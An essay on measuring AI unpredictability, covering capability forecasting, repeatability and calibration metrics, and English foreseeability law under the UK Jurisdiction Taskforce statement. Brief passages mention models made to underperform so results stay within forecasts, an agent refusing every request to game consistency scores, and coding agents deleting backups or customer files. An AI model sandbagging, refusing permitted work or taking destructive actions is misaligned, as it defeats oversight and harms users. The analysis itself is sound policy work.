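OpenAI had some success with this approach for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company used smaller training runs, with as little as a thousandth of the compute, to forecast the average logarithm of the model's pass rate on HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks. The logarithm helps because it turns the multiplication in the table into addition, so log(p^10) becomes 10 × log(p). The average followed a smooth trend, but performance on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew.

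The debate remains unresolved. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that a carefully chosen metric can remove some, but not all, of the irregularity.

### How well researchers can forecast task scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined data on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, it got worse, went up and down, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

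Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies and found different trends on three of the ten tasks they shared. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. Some of the irregularity may reflect the experiments more than the models. For example, one task seemed to have no trend only because the models in that study were too similar.

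Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, challenged the view that such forecasts are unreliable. They skipped the loss and fitted task accuracy directly to training compute:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and C is compute. They fitted the formula on smaller runs and then predicted 12 benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems.

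This is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The team used the same design and training data for every run, while a company building a new frontier model usually changes both. The largest run used about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/250 of the AI Act's threshold. The team also fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points better than guessing. This is statistically sensible, but it means the method can't forecast an ability that none of the small models has begun to show, which is the case that worries regulators most.

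*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learned from the training histories of many open models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The network relies partly on the accuracy a model has already reached during training, so it is better suited to updating a forecast than to making one before training starts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that nobody had tested the earlier methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

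Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to a regulator's problem in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used thousands of finished models, post-training included, from many developers. For each level of compute, they estimated a benchmark score that only 2% of models should exceed, then checked whether models from the following quarter stayed within that limit. On four of six benchmarks, the share that did was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

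A difference of two percentage points can mean twice as many surprises as expected, if 4% of new models exceed a boundary that only 2% should exceed. Zhang and colleagues also restricted the test to levels of compute they had already seen, so it covered newer models but not larger ones.

Mathematics scores kept exceeding the boundary. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters scored about 3% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark at the start of their data and about 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, scores rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast of mathematical ability based on size alone would have been wrong by about 90 percentage points, because training methods had improved so much.

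### Two surprises in 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year implied a little less than 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster, she chose 24 hours as her median, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

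METR then estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Her first forecast had depended heavily on the choice of trend. Starting from five hours, two doublings in a year give 20 hours, but doubling every four months gives 40.

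The January forecast was about December, so it had not failed by March. It may be impossible to tell whether it ever did, because nearly all of Cotra's 15-to-40-hour range lies above the 16 hours that METR's earlier tasks could measure reliably. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that meant a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it would be at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. But Faisal doesn't give a success rate, and METR has changed its tasks since January.

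Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Before GPT-5's release, ryan_greenblatt found some arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling and thought such progress might mean eight-hour horizons by August 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

Measuring a forecast's error requires agreement on which outcome to compare it with. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has erred in both directions, depending on the measure. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the scenario called for 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by about August 2025, but the best models had reached 75%. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. In the same month, Naam calculated that the scenario's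 80% time horizons were more than 100 times as long as those on internal work at OpenAI and Google.

The other surprise was in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

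Someone protecting a computer network lost roughly seven months of preparation time, which is more useful to know than the figure in index points. However, the result covers only exploiting flaws, not finding them. Companies using Mythos Preview reported far more serious flaws in April and May than in 2025, but they were also spending much more on the search, and earlier models may already have been good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, when curl's maintainers tried it.

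Epoch AI fitted its trend after Mythos Preview came out, so its estimate doesn't show what anyone had predicted, though it is good evidence that the model was unusually capable. Much of the jump came from results on a few tests, including two that became available only after people had begun comparing the model with GPT-5.5. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was also very close to GPT-5.5, so forecasters would have had to specify which version they meant.

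Trends can also change speed. The 1.9-fold acceleration reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) is METR's central estimate. At that rate, a forecaster who extended the old trend would have been about 11 months behind after a year. Across METR's full interval, the error would range from about 4 to 24 months.

### Forecast error as a metric

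The most direct way to measure this kind of unpredictability is to score forecasts. Before training, a forecaster predicts a range for the model's result on each test, with 80% confidence that the result will fall within it. After training, about one in five results should fall outside their ranges. If many more do, the model's abilities were harder to predict than the forecaster believed.

One missed forecast is weak evidence, because Cotra's range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should miss 40% of the time even if her judgment is perfect. Ten independent 80% ranges should produce two misses on average, and five or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But ten tests of one model aren't independent, because a model that is stronger than expected will probably exceed several forecasts at once. A reliable record therefore requires forecasts for many models, and a developer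 may release only a few major ones a year.

If only misses are counted, forecasters can also do well by being vague, since a range of 0% to 100% never fails. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a boundary that ignored compute missed its intended coverage by 3.6 percentage points on average, not hugely worse than the 2.2 points for their fitted curve. Statisticians therefore use scores that also penalise width. For an 80% range, one such score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside the range, and lower is better. If the result is 70%, a forecast of 40% to 60% scores 20 + (10 × 10) = 120, a forecast of 30% to 75% scores 45, and a forecast of 0% to 100% scores 100. For safety, it also makes sense to count results above the range separately, because nobody will have prepared for abilities at that level.

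### Whether a law could use it

Forecast error would be a poor general legal test of unpredictability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's definition refers to an unpredictable relationship between a system's input and its output, not to whether anyone foresaw the system's abilities before training. Forecast error fits better in a rule about precautions during development. For example, if a developer's models had repeatedly exceeded its forecasts, a regulator could require it to test more often during training.

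A measure of unpredictability based on forecasts depends on the forecaster as well as the model. A careless forecaster makes every model look unpredictable, and two competent forecasters can produce different scores for the same model. A regulator could reduce this problem by also scoring the forecasts of a fixed procedure, such as extending the trend of the previous 18 months. If the procedure's forecasts were right and the developer's were wrong, the developer's forecasting was probably at fault.

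The metric requires forecasts recorded in advance, because once the results are in, it is easy to choose a trend line that makes them look expected or surprising. Developers could deposit dated forecasts with a regulator, along with the exact tests, tools and token budgets. This would add little work, because they already run most of the tests, and an outsider could later check the score. But a new model's score is available only after training, so when choosing precautions for that training, the developer would have scores only for its earlier models.

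Developers could also game the metric by forecasting only easy tests or by making a model underperform so that its results stay within the forecast range. If the law penalised only results above the range, developers could forecast very high abilities every time. A regulator could discourage this by requiring developers that predict dangerous abilities to tighten security before training. Developers that predict harmless abilities would face extra scrutiny if the model exceeded the forecast.

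## Unpredictability in use: how much a released model's behaviour varies

A developer could forecast every test score of a new model correctly, and its customers might still not know what the model will do with their next request. Once a model is in use, unpredictability means that people can't tell how it will respond to a particular input. Evaluators can split this into three questions and measure each separately:

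- **Repeatability:** does the same input give the same result every time?
- **Robustness to rewording:** do small, harmless changes of wording alter the result?
- **Advance warning:** can anyone say beforehand which inputs the model will get wrong?

### Random doesn't mean unpredictable

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same input always produces the same output. In practice, the output can still vary. A busy server may add up the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then gives slightly different totals, which can change which token is most probable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and agents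 still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others.

Removing all the randomness wouldn't make a model predictable, though. Many websites store passwords in scrambled form, using a function that always turns the same password into the same string of characters, but nobody can tell what string a new password will produce without running the function. A roulette wheel is random, and nobody can predict the next spin, but the casino knows the odds well enough to plan its income for the year. An insurer may find it easier to cover a model that behaves like the roulette wheel.

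### Repeating the same task

The usual measure of repeatability is pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. Yao and co-authors used it in 2024 to test customer-service agents. It is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run the tests and discard failures, but a company whose agent issues refunds needs pass^k because every attempt counts.

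If a model succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds on all eight attempts at a task, is 0.9^8, or 43%. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8) / 2, or 58%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. A benchmark that reported only the average would give all three models the same score. Users could test the third model to find the tasks it fails and give those to someone else, but they couldn't do this with the first, which can fail on any task.

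Rabanser and colleagues use a related measure, outcome consistency. For each task they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the results over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. In their example, an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts scores only 0.04. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks (the GAIA benchmark) and customer-service tasks (τ-bench), with five attempts at each. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But with only five attempts per task, an agent with an even chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 rather than 0, because five attempts can't split evenly.

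Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues put the same question to a model at least 30 times. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose a model's code passes a software test 90% of the time, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 0.1, which is the sum of the squared bias (0.1² = 0.01) and the variance (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 90% in this example.

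The table applies all three measures to the models in the example above.

| Pattern of success | Average | pass^8 | Outcome consistency | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% | 0.64 | 90% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 58% | 0.68 | 80% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 0% |

In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, the share of error that was random rather than systematic rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent with one another than shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the rise. As Qwen3 models got larger, the random share fell on easy questions but stayed level or grew on the hardest ones. Averaging several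 answers reduced the random error and left the systematic error unchanged, but it can't be applied to an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

The random share would be a strange basis for a legal rule because it measures the type of error, not the amount. A model that passes each test 99% of the time has a random share of 99%, while one that passes each test 50% of the time has a random share of 50%. A regulator who treated a high share as a sign of danger would therefore penalise the better model.

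Whether an error is systematic or intermittent matters after an accident. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement suggests that experiments, including simulations with different inputs, may help to prove what caused the harm. If the error was systematic, an expert who repeats the input will probably see it again. If the model fails on that input only 10% of the time, the expert needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, and at 1% the expert needs 299. A single correct answer on a rerun is therefore weak evidence for the defendant.

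### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested repeats and small changes together. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture. The type of task and its difficulty stay the same within a family, but the right answer may change, so this isn't purely a test of rewording.

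Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The researchers then calculated the chance that four attempts, drawn at random from the six, would all be correct:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct answers, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five correct answers out of six, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 attempts are correct. The table shows the best model, the worst and two others.

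| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | 16 attempts across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to be correct. If a model was right 97% of the time and its errors fell purely at random, it would get all 16 right in about 61% of families. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

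GPT-6.2 Astra is nearly deterministic but not fully predictable. Its scores for one attempt and for four attempts are almost the same, so it got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Testers would learn almost nothing new by repeating a question, but they would learn more by changing it slightly, since the model's score drops by five points across a family. On average over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

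These percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, which is below the best models' scores, and nobody tested whether they could be right 16 times in a row. The models' scores also depend on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rises from 63% at low reasoning effort to 81% at high. The exam also counts a refusal as a failure, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score by about four points, although a refusal usually does less harm than a confident wrong answer.

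### Harmless changes of wording

Rabanser and colleagues tested rewording on its own. They had a language model write five paraphrases of each task, then divided the agent's success rate on the paraphrases by its rate on the original wording, capping the score at 1. Agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or rearranged the data those tools returned, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely. Most of the leading models lost little on the customer-service tasks, while several dropped noticeably on the research tasks. The researchers suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas an agent searching the web may follow a completely different search path.

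The ratio can miss variation because it compares averages. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, failing tasks 1 and 2 with the original wording and tasks 3 and 4 after rewording. It solves eight tasks each time, so it gets a perfect robustness score even though the result changed on four tasks. A customer whose request is task 3 would not consider this agent robust. Counting the tasks whose result changed would be a better measure for legal purposes.

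Models are sometimes more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave matching answers to differently worded questions on values about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so 100% of the time. The order of the options can still affect a model's answers. In the same paper, reversing the options in a survey question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing the first category by about 4 percentage points and the share of a Mistral model's answers in that category by about 11, but hardly changed an OpenAI model's answers. A model that stays consistent under one kind of harmless change may therefore not do so under another.

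### Whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong

An unreliable agent is easier to manage if it can flag its own likely mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues call this ability predictability and treat it as a separate dimension of reliability. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100, then compared the ratings with the results in three ways.

**Calibration** is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. To calculate the score, the researchers group tasks with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, average the gaps (weighted by the number of tasks in each group) and subtract the result from 1.

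**Discrimination** is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

**The Brier score** combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Here are three imaginary agents that each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks:

| Agent's stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
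|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every task | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 90% on 60 tasks (54 succeed), 40% on 40 tasks (16 succeed) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The agent that always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which work to check. If a company checked only the 40 tasks on which the third agent stated low confidence, it would catch 24 of the 30 failures.

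Recent models were better calibrated than older ones, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not noticeably on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Even in customer service, most models' ratings were no better than chance for choosing which results to trust. So developers seem to have taught models roughly how often they fail, but not how to recognise individual failures.

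The agents gave these ratings after finishing the task. If an agent sends money to the wrong account and then reports 40% confidence, the company has a reason to investigate, but it is too late to stop the payment. To prevent harm, the agent would have to give its rating before any step it can't undo, and this study didn't test how accurate such ratings would be.

### Predicting failures from the question

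Other people can also try to predict a model's mistakes from the question alone. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a study that *Nature* later published, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above, for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding other people's beliefs. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale.

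A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability. For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program on the 18 ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They trained it separately for each of 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1.

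| Questions to predict | Discrimination | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A forecaster who knew only a model's average score would give every question the same forecast, and so would score 0.5 for discrimination. The new method does much better, and it gives its warning before the model starts work. But at 0.75, when it compares a success with a failure, it ranks the failure as the likelier success about one time in four. Its accuracy also fell most for the reasoning models, which are the most like today's models. The benchmarks contained few agent tasks, so the results don't show how well the method would predict an agent's mistakes over a long job.

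How hard people find a question seems to be a poor guide to how well a model will answer it. In Humanity's First Exam, the types of question that people found hardest tended to be the ones that models answered best. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects in pictures was among the models' weakest areas. Models did no better on questions that all four human testers solved than on questions that only three solved.

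Someone who had studied the test results could do better. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, so a warning about images would cover most of them. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and did well on the other three. A developer could therefore learn something about its own model from other companies' failures. It would learn less from its own model's results on similar questions, because a model that failed one variant in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others.

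### Which measure fits the Taskforce's phrase

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's definition of AI refers to an "unpredictable relationship between input and output". HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that the draft definition aimed to capture characteristics that are unique to AI and cause much of the perceived legal uncertainty. Repeatability is a poor measure of those characteristics, because a program that draws lottery numbers gives a different result every time but raises none of the difficulties the Taskforce had in mind. A language model that always gave the same answer to the same question could also still give answers that nobody expected.

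Calibration doesn't fit well either, because it measures how well a model judges its own work. Robustness to rewording is closer, since people would naturally call a relationship unpredictable if a trivial change in the input caused a large change in the output. Predicting results on unseen questions is the closest match, because it directly tests whether someone who has the input can work out what will follow.

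Even this method predicts only whether an answer will be right. Suppose it correctly forecasts that a medical chatbot will answer a patient's question wrongly. The forecast would be the same whether the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor unnecessarily or to take twice the safe dose. The Taskforce's phrase is about outputs, and a lawyer will usually want to know what kind of wrong output to expect.

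As with forecasts of new abilities, the result also depends on the predictor. On tasks left out of training, Zhou and colleagues got 0.81 with their scales and 0.74 for the same models with a simpler method based on the words in the question.

The definition probably doesn't require a measurement. Nobody programs a frontier model's outputs in advance, however consistent they are, so every such model meets the draft's description of an autonomous entity. But the Taskforce seems to recognise degrees of unpredictability. A&O Shearman's summary mentions that systems of several agents, or agents with more autonomy, can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways. The sensible reading is that whether a system meets the definition depends on how it was built, and that measurements become useful later, when a court asks what precautions someone should have taken. The answer depends partly on whether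 the harm was foreseeable, which is a separate legal question.

### Whether any of these measures can supply a cut-off

None of these studies proposes a legal cut-off. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it deploys an agent beyond a pilot, but they don't say what those scores should be.

A general cut-off would be hard to defend, partly because the number of attempts is arbitrary. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 92% and a pass^100 of 37%. The choice of tasks and the accuracy of the answer key matter as much. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Almost all the agents' predictability scores then improved, because a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident. The margins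 of error are also wide. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Neon's family score was 86%, plus or minus six points, so a cut-off of 85% would classify it more or less by chance.

Developers could also game some of the measures. An agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, because it always fails. Its pass^k would be zero, so a regulator could require both measures. If a law applied only to systems above a certain level of unpredictability, it would not cover the most reliable models, even if people trusted them with the most dangerous work.

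A cut-off for a particular job is easier to justify, because it can be based on the harm a failure would do. If a company handles 10,000 refund requests a month and can afford to find and correct ten mistakes, its agent needs a failure rate of no more than 0.1%. The plain average is the right measure here, since each request arrives once and the mistakes add up. Pass^k would be better for a job in which one failure ruins the whole job, such as a payroll run that repeats the same calculation for every employee.

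The cut-off should also depend on how much people check the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its work before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

Proving that an agent meets such a standard takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the refund agent's failure rate is below 0.1%, the company would need to run about 3,000 realistic test requests with no failures. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model, and the result would be weak evidence about requests unlike those tested.

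## What courts mean by foreseeable, and whether tests can show it

When an AI system harms someone, its developer's test results matter partly as evidence of foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. In a statement published on 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce made foreseeability the main limit on liability for autonomous AI. It considers a developer or deployer (a company that puts the system to use) "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons reports that much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have supervised it.

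Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places this rule in the Taskforce's discussion of intervening causes, which are independent events that break the chain between a defendant's conduct and the harm. A criminal's decision to stab someone usually breaks the chain, so the maker of the knife isn't liable. The Taskforce applies similar reasoning when criminals misuse AI, except where the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant should have prevented the misuse. An AI's own act resembles a human decision, but nobody can sue an AI, so if its act broke the chain, there might be no one to hold responsible.

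The rule's position in the statement suggests that it removes an excuse and that claimants must still prove carelessness. "Highly likely" may also be optimistic. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce accepts that at higher levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing law.

The Taskforce is more lenient towards developers of foundation models. Whittaker summarises its view as being that they are unlikely in most circumstances to be liable for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses" of general-purpose models. People can use such a model for almost anything, so it is hard to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular use. This helps a developer whose chatbot a clinic unexpectedly used to set drug doses. It helps less if a coding agent deletes a customer's files while doing the job it was sold for, because the developer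 clearly expected that use, even if the deletion was a surprise.

### The kind of harm, not the exact event

English judges ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the kind of damage that occurred, not the exact accident. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly let oil leak into Sydney Harbour. Hot metal from welding set it alight, and a wharf burned. The Privy Council, the court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the defendant wasn't liable for the fire. The defendant could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of damage, and the defendant couldn't reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

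In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends largely on how broadly a judge describes it. A year after *Hughes*, in *Doughty v Turner*, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a man burned when a vat of molten chemicals erupted. A cover had fallen into the vat, and a splash was foreseeable, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. A judge could describe an AI accident as "loss of data" or as "deletion of backups by an agent trying to free disk space", and the second description would make it easier for the developer to argue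 that the harm was unforeseeable.

Whether harm is foreseeable also depends on the evidence about what people knew. In a second case about the Sydney fire, which the Privy Council decided in 1966, the owners of two damaged ships sued the same defendant. This time the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. Stopping the leak would have cost nothing, so the defendant was liable. The court found the fire foreseeable in this case but not in the first because the evidence was different. Test results could similarly affect whether a court finds the harm foreseeable in an AI case.

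The Taskforce's rule refers to kinds of *act*, while these cases are about kinds of *harm*. The difference could matter in the Law Commission's example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody knows whether the robot mistook the child for rubbish or concluded that the house would stay cleaner without the child's mess. Either act might seem unforeseeable, but anyone could foresee that a robot sharing a home with an infant might injure the child somehow, and the Law Commission considers that sufficient. A court applying the Taskforce's rule would probably describe the act just as broadly, since a narrow description would let defendants escape liability whenever an AI did something strange.

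### Random errors can be foreseeable

Suppose a model invents a source in 0.5% of its answers, at random. Nobody can say which answer will contain the next invented source. But the chance of at least one in 1,000 answers is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^1000 = 99.3%

If a model makes errors in 0.5% of its answers, 1,000 answers will contain five errors on average, and between one and ten about 98% of the time. In 100,000 answers there will be about 500 errors, rarely fewer than 450 or more than 550. As use grows, the total becomes easier to predict, but each error remains as unpredictable as before. A law firm that filed the model's answers in court without checking them could hardly call an invented case unforeseeable. In 2025, the Law Commission was already reporting numerous examples of lawyers doing this.

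High variation can therefore go with complete foreseeability, and the consistency metrics in the previous section can't settle the legal question.

The 99.3% figure assumes that errors are independent. If the model invents sources in half of its answers about an obscure field, which accounts for 1% of questions, and nowhere else, the average is still 0.5%. Most users would then never see an invented source, but a specialist in that field would see them in half of the model's answers. A developer that knew about this pattern would find it harder to defend against the specialist's claim than a developer that knew only the average.

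The Law Commission imagines that its robot never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. As with the refund agent in the previous section, such a record doesn't rule out a small failure rate. After 10,000 tests without an injury, the rate could still be as high as about three injuries in 10,000 cleaning sessions, or about three a day among 10,000 robots that each clean once a day. The Law Commission points out that even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable in negligence law.

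Tests that find no problems are more useful for showing that the developer was careful. A developer that took all reasonable precautions hasn't breached its duty, so it isn't liable in negligence even if the injury was foreseeable. For a product with millions of users, almost any kind of error that appears in testing is foreseeable, so the harder question will usually be which precautions were reasonable.

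### The liability-gap argument

Some scholars have argued that autonomous AI could leave victims with nobody to sue, including Matthew Scherer in an influential paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). One of his examples was a program that studied images of breast cancer and found that the tissue around the tumour helped to predict survival, which pathologists hadn't expected. A system that finds solutions people overlook may also cause harm that they don't foresee. Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) considers people, such as doctors, who rely on AI to make decisions. If the AI is useful because it detects patterns they can't see, they may also be unable to tell when it is wrong.

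Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, also start from autonomy and unpredictability, noting that autonomy shifts control from users to producers while errors may be hard to foresee. Put step by step, the argument is:

1. A defendant is liable in negligence only for reasonably foreseeable harm.
2. An autonomous system chooses how to pursue its goal, so nobody can predict its particular acts.
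3. The harm from those acts is therefore unforeseeable.
4. The system has no legal personality, so the victim can't sue it.
5. No other rule makes anyone pay.
6. The victim is left with the loss.

The third step doesn't follow from the second because a person can foresee a kind of harm without being able to predict any instance of it, as the invented sources illustrate. The Law Commission makes this reply but sees that it may apply too broadly. If "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected", every harm an AI causes might count as foreseeable, and the Taskforce's exception would never apply. The exception has a purpose only if judges describe the kind of act more precisely than "the AI did something harmful".

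The fifth step is also too strong. Contracts allocate many losses. Under English law, producers of defective physical products can be liable without fault, and some organisations have duties they can't delegate. A&O Shearman cites the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that could be liable for a faulty AI diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. Buiten and colleagues add that some legal systems already hold people strictly liable for animals in their care, partly *because* animals are unpredictable. Legislators could treat AI similarly.

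A narrower gap remains. Under English law, someone who has no contract and is harmed by software that isn't part of a physical product may get nothing if everyone involved was careful. The Law Commission doesn't assume that this is wrong, since people already suffer many harms for which nobody is liable. The Taskforce also concedes that gaps may emerge over proving causation, according to the Law Gazette, but this is a problem of opacity rather than foreseeability.

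### Whether a developer gains by not testing

Suppose a university publishes a study in March showing that a popular coding agent sometimes deletes backups when a disk is full. If the agent had done this to a customer in February, the developer might have persuaded a judge that nobody could have anticipated it. If the agent did it in April, that argument would probably fail, even if the agent hadn't changed. Publishing the study made such deletions foreseeable, and the study could later be used as evidence that they were.

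Foreseeability can't be a fixed score for a model. Evaluators can instead provide a dated record of what they found and whom they told. A developer's private test affects what the developer could foresee, and publishing the results also affects what its customers and competitors could foresee. Publishing may help the developer, because a court can reduce the damages awarded to a customer who ignored a warning.

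Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person would have anticipated, not only on what the defendant knew. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty of care if it knew *or should have known* that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that users would find hard to detect. A reasonable developer of a medical tool would test it, so a developer that didn't may still be responsible for errors that testing would have revealed.

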